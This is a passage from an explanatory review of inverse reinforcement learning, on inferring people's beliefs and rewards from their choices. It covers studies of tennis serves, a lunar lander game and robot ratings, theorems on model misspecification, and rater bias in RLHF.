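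D(w, r) = the best policy for (ŵ, r)

where ŵ is the world model the person believes in. The overconfident and underconfident agents in the gridworld experiments planned like this. If false beliefs are the only mistake, the learner has to recover only ŵ and r, which looks much easier than recovering an arbitrary planner.

### A slip and a detour

Suppose three people each choose between a short path, which has a 0.2 chance of a penalty of 15, and a detour, which has a certain penalty of 2. Later, each faces a task in which the penalty of 15 is certain unless they accept a penalty of 10 instead.

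| Person | Believed risk | Penalty | Expected loss on the short path | Choice of path | When the penalty is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.2 | 15 | 3 | detour | pays 10 |
| Underestimates the risk | 0.1 | 15 | 1.5 | short path | pays 10 |
| Accurate, minds the penalty less | 0.2 | 7.5 | 1.5 | short path | accepts the penalty |

Someone who underestimates the risk and someone who minds the penalty less could choose the same path, but the later task separates them. Someone who pays 10 to avoid the penalty values avoiding it at more than 10. If that person also took the short path, the risk they believed in times the penalty was less than 2, so they believed the risk was below 0.2. Two choices are therefore enough to show that they underestimated the risk. To find out by how much, the learner would have to vary the prices. A person who takes the detour only when it costs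 less than 1.5, but would pay up to 15 to avoid the certain penalty, believes the risk is 1.5/15, or 0.1.

Like an exclusion restriction on time preference, this reasoning assumes that the reward is the same in both tasks. It also assumes that the belief cannot matter in one of them. Suppose a person knows that the risk is 0.2 and puts the harm of the penalty at 15, but values the excitement of the short, dangerous path at 1.5. They would also take that path and pay to avoid the certain penalty, and the learner would wrongly conclude that they misjudged the risk. Someone who knows the risk but gives it only half its proper weight, as people sometimes do with gambles, would look the same to the learner.

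For the student, a suitable task might be deciding whether to pay a courier to deliver a finished paper on time. A student who regularly hands in papers late but pays a large fee for the courier does mind being late. Ordinary records may contain few such choices, and the learner has to assume that the student realises the paper will be late without the courier.

### Choices mix three things together

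Rawat and Rust state that a person's choices depend jointly on their rewards, their beliefs about what follows from each action, and their discount factor, and that without further restrictions the choices do not determine all three. In a task with three states and two actions, the policy supplies three numbers, one probability for each state, but there are 16 unknowns. Twelve describe beliefs, because each of the six combinations of state and action needs two probabilities to describe where it leads. One is the discount factor, and three are rewards, even after the researcher has fixed the reward for one action in every state.

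Economists usually remove the beliefs from this list by assuming *rational expectations*, which means people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The researcher can then estimate those probabilities from what happened. Rawat and Rust point out that some newer IRL methods also make this assumption implicitly, even though they work directly from recorded transitions and never estimate any probabilities.

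*Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2021) shows that inferring preferences from choices does not always require assuming rational expectations. In the models it studies, both people's preferences and their subjective beliefs can be inferred from their choices. Given the count above, this result must depend on restrictions built into the models.

The other way out is to treat the reward as known and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust's example is the tennis serve.

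### What tennis players believe about their serves

Researchers can reasonably assume that a professional tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so they can set the reward at 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) used crowdsourced records of professional matches that list whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body. It looked most closely at ten pairings of elite players, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves in each.

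For every pairing, Anderson and colleagues estimated the chances of success in each direction twice. The first estimate used only the results, which were how often a serve landed in and how often the server then won the rally. The second also had to make the server's choices of direction close to the best available, and they interpret it as what the server believed. The three directions were often about equally good according to these inferred beliefs, but not according to the results alone.

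Small errors of this kind matter because tennis scoring turns a small advantage on each point into a larger one in each game. A server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62.3% of games. If Novak Djokovic had not noticed and adapted, Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against him from 71% to about 92% by always serving in the direction that the results showed to be best. Choosing the best of several noisy estimates tends to exaggerate such gains, so Anderson and colleagues also tested the improved strategies against randomly altered chances of success. The strategies still did better than the players' own.

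Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players' main problem was wrong beliefs, and that an inability to optimise mattered much less. This conclusion depends on how far ahead the players plan. They tried models in which the server aims to win the current serve, the current point or the whole game. On a standard measure that balances fit against complexity, the whole-game model was best for only one of the ten pairings, the point model for four and the serve model for three. For the other two, a statistical description with no planning was best. The whole-game model also needed implausibly pessimistic beliefs to explain the serves. If those beliefs had been true, Nadal would have won 64% of his service games against Roger Federer, but he won 79%.

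So even when the goal is known, the inferred beliefs depend on the assumed planner. Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form of the beliefs. They used 44 numbers to describe one pairing's serves and chances, where a completely flexible description would have needed 4,536.

### Inferring how a person thinks the controls work

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply the same idea to people who operate machines. Someone flying a simulated spacecraft may crash because they are wrong about what the thrusters do. Reddy and colleagues assume that the person acts nearly optimally according to their own beliefs, that these beliefs stay the same, and that the learner knows how the machine really works. Their method also needs the rewards for the tasks it learns from. It could in principle work without these rewards, but they found that the right beliefs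 were then usually too hard to learn.

An ordinary program learns how a machine works by recording what follows each action. That doesn't work here, because what the person expected to happen often never happened. The learner has to work backwards from the choice of action. Writing T for the person's believed transition probabilities, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], with the sum running over every next state s′

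V is the smooth maximum of the Q-values, as in soft value iteration, and the person chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula. The learner fits one T, shared by all tasks, together with a separate set of Q-values for each task, so that the Q-values predict the person's actions and the equation holds as nearly as possible.

With a single task, this search has a useless solution. If the person is trying to reach a target, the learner can suppose they believe every action leads straight there, which makes any behaviour look sensible. The learner can fit nearly any reward function that depends only on the state in a similar way, by supposing the person believes that whatever they actually do leads to the best state and anything else leads to the worst. Their behaviour is then optimal given those beliefs, whichever states are best and worst. Recovering ŵ and r for a perfect planner with unrestricted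 beliefs is therefore almost as hard as interpreting an unrestricted planner.

Using several tasks with different known targets rules out this solution, because a person with fixed beliefs cannot expect every action to lead to a different place in each task. This applies the same-planner assumption to beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also tried requiring every outcome the person expects to be one that some action could really produce, so a person might confuse left with right but could not expect to teleport.

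One test of the method used simulated people in a 7×7 grid whose arrow keys did not do what they thought. The method inferred their beliefs about the keys more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and when the keys were scrambled the same way everywhere rather than differently from square to square. In another test, a simulated person steered a moving point as if inertia did not exist, and the method recovered exactly that belief.

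Reddy and colleagues then used the inferred beliefs to learn the rewards of new tasks, following the same two steps as Algorithm 1 of Shah and colleagues. The learner recovered accurate rewards from a person with scrambled keys, while standard IRL, which assumed that the person knew what the keys did, could not. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first.

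### Twelve people and a lunar lander

The study with people used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve participants played it with and without help. The learner was given the goal and data from each player's five attempts at each of nine landing sites. It searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for those under which the players' actions would have made the most sense. The speed of the game mattered far more than the other settings, and the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

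To help a player, the program inferred what the player expected a key press to do, then took whichever action would really have that effect. Players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Nobody knows what the players really believed, so Reddy and colleagues treat the success of the help as evidence that the inferred beliefs were right. This evidence is fairly weak, because the help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft would be easier to land even for a player who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. Such a player might also act as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues compared the help only with no help, so their results can't show whether the players had false beliefs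 or slow reactions. They also used only simulated people to test whether the method can infer an unknown reward.

### When ignoring beliefs reverses the preference

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) infers beliefs and rewards together, without anyone supplying the rewards. However, it relies on asking people to watch a robot and rate its actions, which goes beyond observing behaviour. The method also requires knowledge of what the robot's actions really do, and prior probabilities for both the rewards and the beliefs.

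It assumes that a person imagines how the robot ought to act, given what they want and what they think the robot can do, and then rates the robot by how closely it matches:

rating = highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π is the policy the person has in mind and n is the number of steps. If that policy gives the robot's two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6, so the robot gets 60% of the highest rating.

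In a simulated test, a robot moved around a grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated person thought that "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up, so they gave "up" a high rating when they wanted the robot to go down. A learner that assumes the person knows what "up" does concludes that they want the robot to go up. Two methods that ignored the false belief inferred rewards close to the opposite of the true ones. Gong and Zhang's method got the pattern of rewards right, with about half the error (12.2, against 23.3 and 26.7).

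They found a similar reversal with people. Participants rated a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one, and both robots did exactly the same things. Beforehand, the participants answered two questions on a five-point scale:

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot |
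|---|---|---|
| How much likelier is a spill with an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

Gong and Zhang had programmed the humanoid to be less likely to spill than the wheeled robot, but the participants believed the opposite. From the ratings, Gong and Zhang's method inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet, which matched the participants' answers. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet.

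The study shows that the danger is real, but not how often it arises. Only 12 people in each group gave valid responses, and Gong and Zhang chose the spill rates themselves. The inferred preferences could be checked only against the participants' own answers.

Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not apply to their problem, because the theorem depends on leaving the planning process completely open and they fix that process. They are right about the theorem, but choices can still be ambiguous when the planning process is fixed, as with the two people on the short path, who plan in exactly the same way. Gong and Zhang accept that more than one combination of beliefs and rewards can fit the ratings, and they use priors to help choose between the combinations.

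### How far known behaviour constrains new choices

Suppose an agent has no false beliefs at all about the tasks in which an observer has watched it, and the observer knows what it wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that its choices in a new environment can still be unpredictable. They are researchers at Google DeepMind and write about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent that meets their assumptions:

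- The agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility according to its own model of cause and effect.
- In the familiar environment, its beliefs about what each decision leads to are correct. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent *grounded*.
- The observer sees the circumstances, decisions and results, including the utility (their word for reward), and has data on every possible decision.

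In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. All of these patients do well on B, and half of them do well on A. The system now has to treat people who take another drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in that range.

The records show what happens to the 40% who were in the range anyway, but not what would happen to the other 60% if a drug put them there, so the system could believe anything about that. B might succeed for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. B's advantage is therefore between −40 and +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the patients that predict the same observations. In one, B succeeds for 80% and A for 20%, while in the other, B succeeds for 40% and A for 80%. An observer can't tell which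 of these the system believes, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Their main theorem says exactly when the observer can exclude a decision. It concerns a new environment in which something sets one or more variables to known values and leaves everything else alone, and the agent knows about the change. The observer can be sure that the agent will not make a certain decision if and only if some other decision is better even when one compares the worst that the records allow for the other decision with the best that they allow for this one. When there is no further information about the individual case and each result is simply good or bad, decision d excludes decision d* if

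P(z and good | d) > P(z and good | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)

where z is the value that the change imposes. If 90% of patients had been in the blood-pressure range to begin with, B would succeed for at least 90% and A for at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the observer could exclude A. The more common the new conditions already were, the more the old behaviour reveals. If the inequality fails for every alternative, some model that fits all the records makes d* the better choice.

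Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range, if its beliefs are correct in all of them. But if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the observer can't exclude any decision, however much data there is. The observer also can't tell from behaviour whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well if they had belonged to another group.

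People with false beliefs about familiar tasks, like the student, do not meet the second assumption. Bellot and colleagues analyse the case where this assumption holds only approximately. If the system's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total, the range for B's advantage widens to between −55 and +88 points.

The observer may also know only approximately what the agent wants. Suppose the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the recorded measure in at least 90% of the cases where that measure is good. The range is then −64 to +82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the recorded measure relates to what the system wants, the range is −100 to +100, and the behaviour does not constrain the system's next choice.

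## When the assumed model of the person is slightly wrong

In Bellot and colleagues' treatment example, slightly wrong beliefs made the agent's next choice only a little harder to predict. A small error can do much more damage when a learner infers rewards. No assumed planner matches a real person exactly, so every method described so far is *misspecified* to some degree, meaning its family of human models does not contain the true one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

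### More data does not correct the error

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) points out that inverse reinforcement learning checks its model only against actions. Nobody observes the reward function, so a learner with a faulty model of the person picks whatever rewards best compensate for the fault. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a learner that assumes people have full knowledge may infer that they wanted a walk.

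In a longer example, similar to the student's late paper, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. The work is worth −1 to her, and finishing brings a reward R that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the ninth.

One learner assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning that the task isn't worth doing. When she finishes on the last day, it attributes the whole record to noise, and its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the task.

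The learner that predicts a person's behaviour best is not always right about what the person wants. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person loves boring work predicts 99 days correctly. A learner that identifies the real goal but is slightly wrong about how the person plans might predict only 98. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first learner would wrongly predict that the person would ignore it.

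Steinhardt and Evans accept that the finer detail in a real record might favour the right goal. But they note that language-modelling programs that ignored the tree structure of grammar had predicted text better than programs that represented it.

In their last example, Bob smokes and would continue even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across hypothetical situations, so even unlimited data of this kind would not lead standard IRL to reject it. Most people would still not want a helper to offer Bob cigarettes, but that judgement rests on a normative assumption about addiction.

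### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct human model guarantees nearly correct rewards. In their setting, a list of numbers, θ, describes the reward function, and the learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the error in the human model by the *KL divergence*:

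D = Σ π*(a | s) · ln( π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) ), with the sum running over every action a

Here π* is what the person does and π̃ is what the learner's model predicts for someone with the same rewards. D is zero when the model's predictions match the person's choices exactly, and about 0.037 if the person picks one of two options 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%.

Their first result is negative. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person for whom D is as small as one likes in every state, yet the learner's squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

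In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They are better off with low numbers if θ is near 0 and with high numbers if it is near 1. Their θ is near 0, but they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval around 1. A learner that uses this model and sees only one choice, the number 1, wrongly infers that θ is near 1. Yet the model predicts the person's choices almost perfectly overall if the interval is a trillionth wide, because the person then picks from it less than once in a thousand choices.

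### When a better model does guarantee better rewards

The construction places the bias exactly on the observed action, which the person hardly ever takes. Hong and colleagues therefore also considered the average over all the records that a person might produce. Under one further condition, they prove that

average of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) · D

where θ̃ is the inferred value, θ* is the true one, and D is now an average over the states that the person visits.

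The condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires the fit to get worse at an increasing rate as θ moves away from its best value, and the number c measures how sharply this happens. With unlimited data, the true rewards fall short of a perfect fit only because the model is slightly wrong, and the shortfall is D. The inferred rewards fit at least as well as the true ones but no better than perfectly, so the two fits differ by at most D. An error of size d in θ worsens the fit by at least (c/2)·d², so d² is at most 2D/c. With D = 0.037 and c = 1, θ is wrong by at most about 0.27.

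Roughly speaking, the condition fails when an action becomes less attractive as a reward grows and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a 3×3 grid in which going up from the centre is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so it is 8 both for θ = 2 and for θ = 8. A slight error in the model of the person could move the learner's estimate from one of these values of θ to the other.

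They also prove that D is at most proportional to the error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, but the constants are huge. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula guarantees only that D is at most 500. By comparison, D never exceeds 1.6 even for a model that predicts random choice among five actions. For people who look far ahead, this guarantee is too loose to be useful, and the experiments are better evidence.

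In three small gridworlds, simulated people could go to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some people underestimated this risk and others discounted the future too steeply, but the learner assumed they did neither. The learner's error in inferring the goal's value grew at most linearly with D. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in *Lunar Lander*, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from pilots who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly.

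Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these people and used it as the demonstrator. They gave the learner a series of human models, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner located the pad, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred location.

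These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in that each had only one unknown number. The theory also assumes that a correct model would identify the reward uniquely.

### Random errors are tolerated, systematic ones are not

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow any reward function and give the learner the person's complete policy. Let f be the planner that the learner assumes and g the person's real one. If the true reward function is R*, the learner sees the policy g(R*) and infers some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). For f to be *robust* to g, every such R′ must be close enough to R*. The assumed planner f must also be able to explain every policy g might produce, and must lead the learner to a reward function close enough to the true one when f is correct.

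"Close enough" can mean that R′ and R* have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Finds the best policies if the person really | Ranks all policies correctly if the person really |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | is optimal | no guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rational | takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | is Boltzmann rational, with any β |

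The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates a lot of random error. The person's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as the best action remains the most frequent one in every state. The student who waits nine times out of ten when starting would be better does not meet this condition.

A wrong β only rescales the rewards here. It did more harm for Ghosal and colleagues, whose learner had only a few demonstrations.

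### A failure caused by the discount factor

A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose the student can hand in a rough paper now, which is worth 0, or write an outline first and finish from it one step later. The student is Boltzmann rational with β = 1 and discounts the future by 0.9 per step. These invented figures follow an example by Skalse and Abate:

| Reward for outlining | Reward for finishing from the outline | Advantage of outlining at 0.9 | Advantage of outlining at 0.95 |
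|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −91 | 100 | −1 | +4 |

The two reward functions differ only by potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.9, so the student outlines 27% of the time under either one. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 concludes in both cases that outlining is worse by 1. If 0.95 is the right standard for the student's long-term interests, that conclusion is wrong in the second case, where the learner has mistaken the student's short-sightedness for a preference.

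A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if the rewards are larger. With rewards of −4,501 for outlining and 5,000 for finishing, the advantage is −1 at a discount factor of 0.9 and +4 at 0.901.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this problem is general. It uses a distance between two reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 for nearly all unrelated pairs. If the learner assumes a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in tasks where actions do not affect what happens next.

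The same holds for transition probabilities. Suppose two people believe a floor is slippery, so that a step to the right takes them straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal chances. One gains 1 from each of these moves. The other loses 1 by moving straight right and gains 2 from each diagonal. Both expect to gain 1 on average, so they behave identically. If the floor is actually not slippery, the first person should step right and the second should not.

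Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann one, is safe against very small differences in behaviour. If someone chooses almost at random, a preference for starting early might give them a 50.1% chance of doing so, and a preference against it a 49.9% chance. An error of 0.2 percentage points would then reverse the inferred goal. The person's preference may still be strong, because a low β makes strong preferences look weak.

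A learner that models the person's discounting correctly may still be unable to work out their reward. In the table, a learner that knew the student's discount factor was 0.9 could not distinguish the two rows, so it could not advise a student who wanted to plan by 0.95. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for hyperbolic discounters and others who don't discount at a steady rate, IRL generally cannot infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

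### Why the worst case and the typical case differ

The theorems require a guarantee for every possible reward function, so one bad pair breaks it. In the outlining example, the bad pairs need a large negative reward that a large later reward almost exactly cancels. If no reward could exceed 10, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would change the advantage of outlining by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

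They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for starting early are numerically very close but lead to opposite advice. Hong and colleagues also assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have.

Both objections are sound, but they don't invalidate the experiments, in which moderate biases caused moderate errors. Skalse and Abate themselves cite Chan and colleagues' simulations as evidence that the errors can shrink as the model improves. A nearly correct model will therefore often give nearly correct rewards, but we have no way to tell from behaviour alone whether a particular person is an exception.

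### A list of biases or a learned planner?

The argument for learning the planner is that nobody can list every mistake people make, and a mistake left off the list distorts the inferred rewards, as Alice's procrastination did. Any reduction in D lowers Hong and colleagues' bound, and a planner learnt from data could reduce D by capturing mistakes that nobody has listed.

However, a learner that doesn't know the true rewards can't measure D, because D compares the person with the model at those rewards. The learner can only measure how well its planner and inferred rewards together predict behaviour, which was a poor guide in the gridworld experiments. A neural network also may not satisfy the log-concavity condition, and it adds planning errors of its own.

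A short list of possible biases has fewer ways to go wrong, and researchers can work out in advance how each one would affect the inferred rewards. But including the right bias is not enough for a worst-case guarantee, because the numbers used in the list, including the discount factor, must also be right.

Researchers could use known-reward tasks to measure D for both kinds of model and keep the better one. Without such tasks, a short list with firm limits on reward size looks safer, because its failures are easier to foresee.

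### Human models behind language models

Developers face the same problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that the basic preference model assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences. A common extension gives each rater their own β, fixed across all contexts, but it still cannot represent systematic mistakes.

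Raters' errors seem to be partly systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two data sets and found that raters' inconsistencies tended in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The result therefore depends heavily on which raters the developer trusts, though this does not establish which verdicts were right.

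Training can then magnify a small error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learnt reward as

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s

where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is an irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour. The trained model multiplies its original probability of giving each answer by exp(r/λ), then rescales, and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. Suppose α is 0.8 and the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers. One has q = 0.8 and s = 0, and the other has q = 0.6 and s = 1. Their learnt rewards are 0.64 and 0.68. With λ = 0.1, the model gives the worse answer 60% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, 98% of the time.

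*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing the assumed β for each response. Lowering it for a whole scenario in which people tend to be biased would also discard the answers of those who avoided the bias. But adjusting β for each response requires a way to recognise biased responses, which the comparisons alone do not provide.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer may be unable to detect a bias at all. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. A biased user sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. To this user, an option that succeeds with probability μ seems to succeed with probability

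ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, an option that works half the time seems to the biased user to work 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really had the success rates the biased user perceives would behave exactly the same way. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore only guess which user it is watching, however long it watches. This holds only if the observer does not know the true success rates.

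People with confirmation bias discount failures more the more they already trust an option. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by making an option fail many times in a row, because an unbiased user will give up on the option and a biased one probably will not. This test requires interfering with what happens to the user, and whether an observer could detect the bias by watching alone is still an open question.
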